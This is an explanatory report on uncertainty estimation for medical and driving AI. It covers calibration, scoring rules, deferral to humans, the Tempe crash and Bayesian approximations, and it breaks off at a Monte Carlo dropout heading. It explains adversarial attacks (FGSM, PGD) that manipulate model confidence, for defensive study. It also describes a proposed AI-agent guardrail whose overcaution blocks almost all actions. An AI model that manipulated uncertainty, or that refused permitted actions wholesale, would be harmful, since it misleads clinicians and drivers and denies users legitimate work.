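# Uncertainty estimation in safety-critical machine learning, and how attackers manipulate it

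## What is a predictive distribution, and how can we tell a good one?

In statistics and machine learning, uncertainty estimation, or uncertainty quantification, means estimating how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. It matters most where mistakes injure people or are very expensive, as in medical diagnosis or automated driving. Systems in these fields can use the estimate to decide whether to act on an answer, withhold it or pass the case to a person. An attacker who can change the estimate can therefore cause harm without changing any of the model's answers.

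### A distribution instead of a single answer

A car's camera system might classify whatever is ahead as a pedestrian, cyclist or road sign. A *point prediction* is a single label, such as "pedestrian". A *predictive distribution* gives a probability for every label. For one image, it might be 96% pedestrian, 3% cyclist and 1% road sign. For another, taken in fog, it might be 40% pedestrian, 35% cyclist and 25% road sign. The point prediction is "pedestrian" for both images, but the distribution for the foggy one gives that label a 60% chance of being wrong.

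*Predictive entropy* compresses the spread of such a distribution into one number:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c), summed over the classes c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. The clear image has an entropy of 0.27 bits and the foggy one 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes.

A neural network normally computes these probabilities from one setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many other settings would fit the same training data about as well, and on a new image they may give quite different probabilities. The Bayesian remedy is to average over all of them. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, write the average as an integral:

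p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

Here x is the input, y the outcome, D the training data and θ a setting of the parameters. The *posterior predictive distribution* averages the probabilities that all parameter settings give to the outcome, weighting each setting by how probable it is given the data. The weights p(θ | D) come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief about each setting by how well the setting explains the data.

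Suppose only two parameter settings were possible, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and they gave "pedestrian" probabilities of 90% and 50%. The posterior predictive probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. Keeping only the likelier setting would give 90% and ignore the doubt about which setting is right. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, warns that an agent acting on such a plug-in estimate is prone to disappointment, meaning worse results than the estimate implied. Real networks have far too many parameters to compute the integral exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

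### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is due to randomness in the outcome itself. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a "5" or an "S". If both are written with the same strokes, more training examples will not settle which one it is. *Epistemic* uncertainty is due to what the model has not learned. The paper's example is a mushroom that a novice cannot classify as poisonous or safe, though study would help. Epistemic uncertainty should be high on an *out-of-distribution input*, which is a kind of input that the training data did not contain.

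The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their names suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can shrink the supposedly irreducible part. For the ambiguous character, seeing the letters on either side would probably reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features.

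The usual way to compute the split is an identity from information theory:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the averaged distribution. Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual models (or parameter settings), and researchers read it as aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is total entropy minus expected entropy. It measures how much one would learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right, and researchers read it as epistemic uncertainty.

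| Pair | Model A (yes/no) | Model B (yes/no) | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Disagreeing | 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both sets of models have the same average prediction, and so the same total entropy, but the entropy has different sources. When the models agree, it comes from each model giving even odds, as for a coin toss. When they disagree, it comes from models that are each certain but contradict each other, so at least one has learned something false. An alarm based on total entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases.

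Researchers dispute whether the two terms really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a learner in complete ignorance, for whom every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Its epistemic uncertainty should be at the maximum, but the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. The disagreeing pair above gets the full 1 bit, even though it has ruled out everything between 0 and 1. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that expected entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and sometimes a very poor one. Neither objection challenges the identity, which is a theorem, but they do mean that a reported epistemic uncertainty of 0.3 bits is a computed quantity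 that only loosely reflects ignorance.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A model can output any probabilities, so we test them against outcomes. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration, in which 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones.

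The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (bin size / n) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 predictions at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right (65%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If all 100 predictions go into a single bin instead, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 74%, so the ECE falls to 0.04. The model hasn't changed, but under-confidence in the second group now partly cancels over-confidence in the first. Simeone notes that no choice of bins fully avoids the problem, because wide bins hide miscalibration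 and narrow bins make the accuracy estimates noisy.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and the forecast is 30% every day. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the base rate gets a measured calibration error at least as low as predicting the true probabilities, under ECE and the other measures then in use. A slightly miscalibrated forecast can be more useful than a calibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a constant, calibrated 50% forecast with one that is two percentage points off on some days and otherwise almost always right, and the second would be more useful to anyone planning their day.

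*Proper scoring rules* catch what calibration misses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the distribution they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice, here written as losses, so that lower is better:

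- The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the forecast probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: (y − q)².
- *Log loss*, or negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

In the rainy town, a better forecaster might split the days into two halves and correctly forecast a 10% chance of rain for one half and 50% for the other. This forecast is also calibrated, but its average Brier score is 0.17, against 0.21 for the constant forecast, and its log loss is 0.51, against 0.61. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) explains that the Brier score splits into a calibration term and a term for *sharpness*, which is roughly how much the forecasts differ between days. Both forecasts are calibrated, so the 0.04 difference in Brier score comes entirely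 from sharpness.

The Brier score and log loss penalize confident mistakes differently. If a model gives an event a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, near the maximum of 1. The log loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%, so a few manipulated predictions can dominate the average log loss.

### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains or defers to a human. Uncertainty can be measured by predictive entropy or any other uncertainty score. Lowering the threshold reduces the *answered share*, the fraction of inputs that get an answer. If wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty scores, it also reduces the error rate among the answers given.

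Papers on the subject call the answered share "coverage", but the word has another established meaning. A *prediction set* is a set of candidate answers, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the coverage of such sets is how often they contain the true answer. From here on, this report uses "coverage" only in the second sense, except in the name of the *risk-coverage curve*, which plots the error rate on answered inputs against the answered share.

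Five predictions are enough to draw one. The table lists them from least to most uncertain. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold just above that prediction's uncertainty.

| Entropy (bits) | Answer | Answered share | Error rate on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | right | 20% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 0.3 | right | 40% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 0.6 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 0.9 | right | 80% | 1/4 = 25% |
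| 1.2 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 = 40% |

The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) summarises the last column. For a finite sample, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines it as the mean of the error rates, which here is 0.197. Abstaining at random would give 0.40 on average, because the expected error rate stays at 40% whatever share is answered; *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this as its baseline. The AURC can range from 0.13, with both wrong answers at the bottom, to 0.71, with both at the top. Every ordering contains the same five answers, so an attacker who only rearranges the entropies can move a system from near the best AURC to the worst while its accuracy stays at 60%.

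AURC has a known bias towards errors at the top of the table. A wrong answer there counts in all five error rates, with full weight in the first, so it adds 0.46 to the AURC, whereas one at the bottom adds 0.04. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this excessive in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They propose dividing the errors by the number of all inputs instead of the answered ones, which reduces the ratio between the two contributions from about eleven to five. In their benchmark, this change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of six data sets, so a narrow win on AURC deserves some suspicion.

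A well-calibrated model can still rank its predictions poorly. Common corrections for miscalibration rescale the confidence scores without changing their order, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proves that such corrections cannot remove ranking errors. The base-rate model is calibrated, but it gives every input the same score, so a threshold accepts either everything or nothing.

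### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The *perturbation budget* ε is the maximum size of the alteration under a given norm, which is a way of measuring size. The most common norm for images is ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, every value can change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

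Within the budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the model's loss the most. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, describe the two standard methods, both of which use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, in other words how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. The *Fast Gradient Sign Method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

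The attack moves every pixel value by the full budget, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. If an input had three values with gradients 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε were 0.01, the changes would be +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss would rise by about 0.008. That increase is negligible, but the contributions add up across a colour photograph, which can have more than 100,000 values.

*Projected Gradient Descent* (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

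xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ))]

If a value ends up more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the budget. Attacks typically run for 10, 20 or 40 steps. For a model that averages over many parameter settings, Feng and colleagues recommend using the gradient of the *averaged* prediction's loss. Averaging the separate gradients usually weakens the attack, which can make a model look safer than it is.

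All of this assumes a *white-box* attacker, who has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A *black-box* attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and must either use the outputs from many queries to estimate how to change the input, or attack a substitute model and hope that the same perturbation works on the original. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

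The main defence is *adversarial training*, which puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ledda and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

For each training input x with true label y, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximisation, which makes training take several times as much computation. Feng and colleagues judged in 2024 that, after nearly a decade of proposed defences, only robustness results obtained this way had held up against attacks of the usual strength. However, the loss L depends on the probability given to the true label and does not include predictive entropy, so any protection that adversarial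 training gives to a model's uncertainty is a by-product.

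## When does a safety-critical decision need more than the best guess?

Decision theory compares actions by their *expected loss*, which is the loss from each possible outcome weighted by that outcome's probability. The best action has the lowest expected loss:

a* = argmin over a of Σ p(y | x) · L(a, y), summed over the outcomes y

Here L(a, y) is the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. In safety-critical work, some mistakes do far more harm than others, and an improbable outcome can dominate the sum if its loss is large enough, making the most probable label a poor guide to action.

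### Braking for a plastic bag

A car detects an object in its lane. Hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000, braking unnecessarily has a loss of 1, and the right action has a loss of 0. If p is the probability that the object is a pedestrian, the expected loss is 1,000p for driving on and 1 − p for braking. Braking is better when 1,000p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

| Best guess | Probability of "pedestrian" | Expected loss of driving on | Expected loss of braking | Better action |
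|---|---|---|---|---|
| plastic bag | 2% | 20 | 0.98 | brake |
| plastic bag | 0.2% | 2 | 0.998 | brake |
| plastic bag | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.9995 | drive on |

The best guess is the same in every row, so software that receives only the label "plastic bag" cannot choose correctly in all of them.

The threshold depends on the losses, and people can reasonably disagree about those. If a lorry is following closely, the loss from hard braking might be 10 instead of 1. That raises the threshold to about 1%, so the car should still brake at 2%.

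The argument also applies to quantities. Suppose a model predicts that a car will need 40 m to stop, both on a familiar dry road and on wet leaves, and 50 m are available. The standard deviation of the prediction might be 2 m on the dry road and 10 m on the leaves. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 50 m is five standard deviations above the mean on the dry road, and the risk of needing more is about 3 in 10 million. On the leaves, 50 m is one standard deviation above the mean, and the risk is 16%. To keep the risk at one in a million, the car would need 49.5 m on the dry road and 87.5 m on the leaves.

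### Chow's rule: when to defer to a human

Selective prediction lets a model pass a case to a person. In breast screening, for instance, a model can handle the mammograms it is confident about and leave the rest to radiologists. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI models that read brain scans, traces the formal treatment of this choice to Chow's reject option.

The derivation is short. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a deferral d. The best available answer is the most probable label, and if its probability is p_max, its expected loss is 1 − p_max. Deferring costs d whatever the label. The system should therefore defer when

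1 − p_max > d, or equivalently p_max < 1 − d

If a radiologist's time costs 5% as much as a misdiagnosis, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 95%.

Chow's rule uses the top probability, and predictive entropy can rank cases for deferral differently. A 50/50/0 split over three diagnoses has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 60/20/20 split has 1.37 bits. An entropy threshold would therefore defer the 60/20/20 case first, although its best answer is more likely to be right. That order is wrong if all errors are equally bad. If some errors are worse than others, the system should compare d, the loss from asking a human, with the lowest expected loss of any action. For the plastic bag at 2%, the action with the lowest expected loss is braking, at 0.98, so asking a human makes sense only if the loss from asking is smaller than the loss from a needless stop.

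The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), for example, tested language models on the Spanish examination for medical residents, where leaving a question blank gives a higher expected score than answering if the chance of being right is below 1/4. Each question has four options, and the largest of four probabilities that sum to one is at least 1/4, so a model that relied on its own probabilities would never leave a blank. The researchers instead sorted each model's answers on seven other examinations into ten groups by confidence. For each answer on the residency examination, they used the accuracy of the group with matching confidence as the chance of being right.

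The analysis so far assumes that the human never errs. If the person who takes over errs with probability h, deferral has an expected loss of d + h, and the model should defer only when 1 − p_max > d + h. Here h is the human error rate on the cases the model hands over, which are probably harder than average for people too. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"; גואטה, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, covered a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam medical centre. In the study, professionals diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly about 37% of the time while remaining very confident. With h = 0.63 and d = 0.05, a calibrated model should defer only when its confidence is below 32%.

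A system can always defer every case, so that policy is a useful baseline. On the medical benchmark in Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, 20 models scored from 73.5 (Claude Opus 5.5) down to −116.6 (Llama 3.1 8B). Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, did worse than a policy of escalating every patient. AI models wrote the reference answers, and some of them are also ranked, so small differences between scores mean little.

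### When a single answer is enough

If all errors are equally harmful and the system has to answer, choosing the most probable label minimises expected loss, and the other labels' probabilities don't affect the decision. A single number can also be enough for numerical predictions. The mean of the distribution minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error.

Unequal losses do not always require a full distribution either. If underestimating the stopping distance by a metre is 99 times as bad as overestimating it by a metre, the best single number is the 99th percentile, which is 44.7 m on the dry road and 63.3 m on the leaves. Engineers can train a model to output this percentile directly. They can also train a classifier to output "brake" or "don't brake", with missed pedestrians weighted 1,000 times as heavily as needless stops. Given enough data, it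 will learn to brake when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about 0.001, without reporting that probability.

These shortcuts fix the losses during training. If a lorry pulls up behind the car and the expected loss from braking rises, the classifier's threshold is wrong, and the engineers must train another model or give this one the lorry as an input. With a predictive distribution, they only have to change the losses in the formula. Predictive distributions are therefore most useful where the losses vary between situations, where several decisions depend on the same prediction, or where the system can defer the decision.

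### When the stated probabilities are wrong

Relying on a distribution can cause harm if its tails are wrong. The dry-road risk of 3 in 10 million was based on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, gives a risk of 0.16% for the same mean of 40 m and standard deviation of 2 m, which is more than 5,000 times as high. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the risk could be as high as 3.8%.

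Errors like this are hard to detect. Suppose a model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.05% in each of 10,000 images, which implies 5 images with a pedestrian, but 50 actually show one. The true rate is 0.5%, so driving on has an expected loss of 5 units per image, compared with about 1 for braking. The car drives on because 0.05% is below the threshold. Yet the expected calibration error is only 0.0045, which would look excellent in a published table. Even a perfect model is hard to verify in this range. Among 10,000 images with a true probability of 0.1%, the number showing a pedestrian typically differs from the expected ten by about three through chance alone. A crude rule, such as braking for any unidentified object in the lane, may be safer than a precise calculation that relies on inaccurate probabilities for rare events.

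Averaging over theories, as the posterior predictive distribution does, can also dilute a danger that only one theory predicts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail for AI agents that relies on the most alarming theory that is still plausible. They rank theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The guardrail blocks an action if any remaining theory gives it too high a probability of harm. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest of these estimates is never below the true probability of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a guardrail as one use of a "Scientist AI", which would make predictions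 without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present the latest version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm from an output with those from abstaining. They prove that, under assumptions about the training process, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm, but the theorem does not cover errors from too little data or computation. The main objection to the approach is that it would block nearly everything. In the 2024 paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten actions that could set off an explosion, and the true theory had a prior probability of 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee then requires an α below 0.00005, and with α close to zero the guardrail rejected almost all actions. In a realistic setting, the true theory would have a far smaller prior probability,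 if it were included at all, and many more theories could each block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution and the difficulty of computing the posterior among their open problems.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

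| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
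| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its current label and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none labelled a pedestrian and most apparently standing still or moving parallel to the car.

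A planner that kept some probability on "pedestrian" throughout could have started to slow the car while the label was still switching. However, the crash is limited evidence for predictive distributions. Uber's software made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, so even with the right label it might not have predicted her path correctly. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which does not require a distribution over labels. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran a simulation in which software with this and other changes processed the sensor data from the crash. The new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

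The decision not to brake hard is a clearer case of expected loss. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 m. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Needless braking does carry a risk in traffic. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed a needless stop. But the delay was the same however strong the evidence of a person ahead. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe. After the crash, Uber removed both restrictions and reported no increase in false alarms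 at test speeds of up to 25 mph.

Uber relied on the human operator to take over in an emergency, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It concluded from earlier research that humans are very poor at monitoring automation, and are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This matters for Chow's rule because the operator of a system that seldom defers may not be ready when it does.

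### RadLE 2.0: a test that scores "I don't know"

Most tests of medical AI count right answers, which rewards guessing. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India first used this kind of scoring in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of 50 difficult diagnostic images. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of the images correctly and trainees 45%, while the best AI model initially scored 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported 51% for Google's new model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

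The lab's 2026 version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also scores confidence, which is rated from 0 to 4 for each answer. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" is allowed and scores zero. The lab has announced a full paper, but for now the main results come from The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

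Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, close to the radiologists, but it did not have the highest confidence-weighted score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would therefore pick a different model from one that wanted reliable deferral. Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. The problem was worst among open-weight models and those trained for medicine, which answered nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

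The scoring rule itself has a limitation. The maximum is 10 points per case. Suppose that lower confidence ratings shrink the gain and the loss in proportion. A model that stakes w points on an answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

w · p − w · (1 − p) = w · (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 1/2, and is then largest at the full stake. A model with 55% confidence would score best by claiming complete confidence, and one with 45% confidence by answering "I don't know". Under that assumption, the score is not a proper scoring rule. It tests whether a model can distinguish confidence above 50% from confidence below it, and rewards exaggeration above 50%. A 50% threshold is also too low for many medical decisions. If a misdiagnosis does nine times as much harm as a correct diagnosis does good, and deferring does neither, the model should answer only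 when its confidence is above 90%.

Other evidence suggests that models are far from meeting thresholds like that. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits in which the average stated confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. If the average is 0.97, at least 85% of the wrong answers must have a confidence of 0.8 or more, so deferring answers below 0.8 would not stop them. An attacker who can raise a model's confidence could get the rest past the threshold too.

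### Do people make better decisions when they see the uncertainty?

The expected-loss argument holds only if whoever receives the probabilities uses them correctly. Software can follow the formula, but a doctor who sees "70% pneumonia" also has the scan, a prior opinion and a view of how good the model is.

Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied how readers of chest images work with language models. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, readers tended to make correct decisions when the model's confidence was high. Confidence scores may help people decide when to trust a model, or models may be more confident on easy cases, which the readers would have got right anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same cases to readers with and without the scores. The study also found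 that well-written rationales made readers more likely to accept correct advice but could lead them to rely too much on wrong suggestions, though expertise seemed to give some protection.

An AI's stated confidence can also override a doctor's own judgement. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* describes studies in which experienced intensive-care physicians deferred to AI recommendations against their own instincts, and radiologists followed incorrect suggestions despite contrary evidence in the image. The MIT-led team proposes prompts that make a language model assess its uncertainty before it answers, and escalate to a human when its confidence is low and the case is complex. This helps only if the model's assessment is right, because a mistake made with high confidence would not be escalated.

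In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar says radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. Rajpurkar and Eric Topol favour giving AI and radiologists separate roles over having them work on everything together. Doctors would then less often have to weigh a model's probability against their own impression of the same image, but the rule for dividing the cases would matter more.

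Even without AI, how a radiologist expresses uncertainty affects a patient's care. Zewe notes in *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* that "possible" in a radiology report may prompt a follow-up, while "likely" can lead to immediate treatment. If a system turns its probabilities into such words, a small change in probability near the boundary between two words can change the treatment.

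## How do Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty, and how good are the approximations?

For a straight line fitted to data, a short formula gives the exact posterior predictive distribution, which is the average prediction over all parameter settings. Neural networks have no such formula, and every practical approximation introduces its own errors.

### Linear regression, where the answer is exact

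Suppose an outcome depends on one input through a straight line plus noise:

y = w₀ + w₁x + noise

The noise has a known variance σ². The prior gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior is then normal too, and so is the predictive distribution. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, use this model as their simplest test case. In slightly different notation, the formulas are:

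predictive mean = vᵀμ

predictive variance = vᵀSv + σ²

Here v is the vector (1, x), μ is the posterior mean of the weights and S is their posterior covariance matrix. The term vᵀSv is epistemic because it comes from uncertainty about the weights, and it shrinks with more data, while the noise variance σ² is aleatoric and remains.

Let σ² be 1, and let the training inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. Each training point then adds 1, on average, to the inverse variance of each weight, which starts at 1. After n points, each weight has a variance of 1/(n + 1), and the predictive variance is

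(1 + x²)/(n + 1) + 1

| Input x | Variance with 10 points | Variance with 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre of the data) | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.01 |
| 10 (far away) | 10.18 | 1.10 |

The extra 990 points reduce the variance by almost 90% far from the centre but hardly change it at the centre, where noise dominates. The outcomes y do not appear in the formula, so the variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not on how well the line fits the data.

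A *Gaussian process* puts the prior directly on functions instead of assuming a straight line. The function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a *kernel* sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, usually less the further apart they are. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and we have one noise-free observation. At a new input whose value has correlation ρ with the observed one, the variance falls to 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.99 for ρ = 0.1. Far from the data, the variance returns to its prior level, whereas the straight line's variance grows without limit. With normal noise, the posterior can still be computed exactly, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats Gaussian processes as a reference for other methods. However, the standard algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of training points, so 100 times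 as much data takes a million times as long.

### Why neural networks need approximations

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so a normal prior no longer leads to a normal posterior. Bayes' rule still tells us how much more probable one weight setting is than another, and researchers replace the exact average with a mean over S settings:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) · Σ p(y | x, θₛ)

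The four methods below differ in how they obtain the settings θₛ. All of them have to deal with a posterior that has many separate peaks, and the settings at some of these peaks give different predictions on new inputs.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) aims to sample from the posterior itself. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, compare it to a particle sliding over a surface. The height of the surface is minus the logarithm of the posterior probability, so probable settings lie in the valleys. Each round has three steps:

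1. The algorithm gives the particle a random momentum.
2. It simulates the particle's motion in many small steps, using the gradient of the surface at each one.
3. It either accepts the end point as the next sample or keeps the old position, with a probability that corrects for numerical errors in the simulation.

Given unlimited time, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces samples from the exact posterior, but each small step needs a gradient computed on the whole training set. Izmailov and colleagues applied HMC to a 20-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set the length of each simulated path to π/2 times the prior standard deviation, or 0.70, and the step size to 0.00001, so each sample took about 70,000 steps. Three independent runs, or chains, of 290 samples each took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with perhaps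 a few hundred for ordinary training. Making the steps 50 times as large cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%, so larger steps did not solve the problem.

Even with this much computation, nobody can confirm that the chains have covered the posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples and found that the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image, more than it would if the chains had fully converged.

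Some samplers reduce computation by calculating gradients on small batches of data. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), for example, adds random noise to ordinary training steps and skips the accept-or-reject step, which makes it much faster but biased.

### Variational inference

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. An engineer chooses a family of simple distributions q(θ), and training looks for the member closest to the posterior. Feng and colleagues give the objective:

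maximise E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term is large when settings drawn from q explain the data well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much q differs from the prior p(θ). Maximising the difference between the two terms is equivalent to minimising the divergence between q and the posterior, but does not require computing the intractable integral.

The usual choice is a *mean-field* family, which gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Each training step draws a set of weights from q, computes the loss and adjusts the means and variances by gradient descent. Learning a mean and a variance for each weight doubles the number of trainable parameters, and each set of weights sampled for a prediction needs its own pass through the network.

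Assuming that weights are independent can badly distort the uncertainty estimate. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best mean-field fit gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because wider independent distributions would include many improbable combinations of weights. A prediction that depends on the sum of the weights has a true variance of 3.8, and one that depends on their difference has a true variance of 0.2, but the approximation gives 0.38 for both. The fit also tends to settle on a single peak of the posterior, and Gillis and Trappenberg say this is why variational networks systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

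### Monte Carlo dropout

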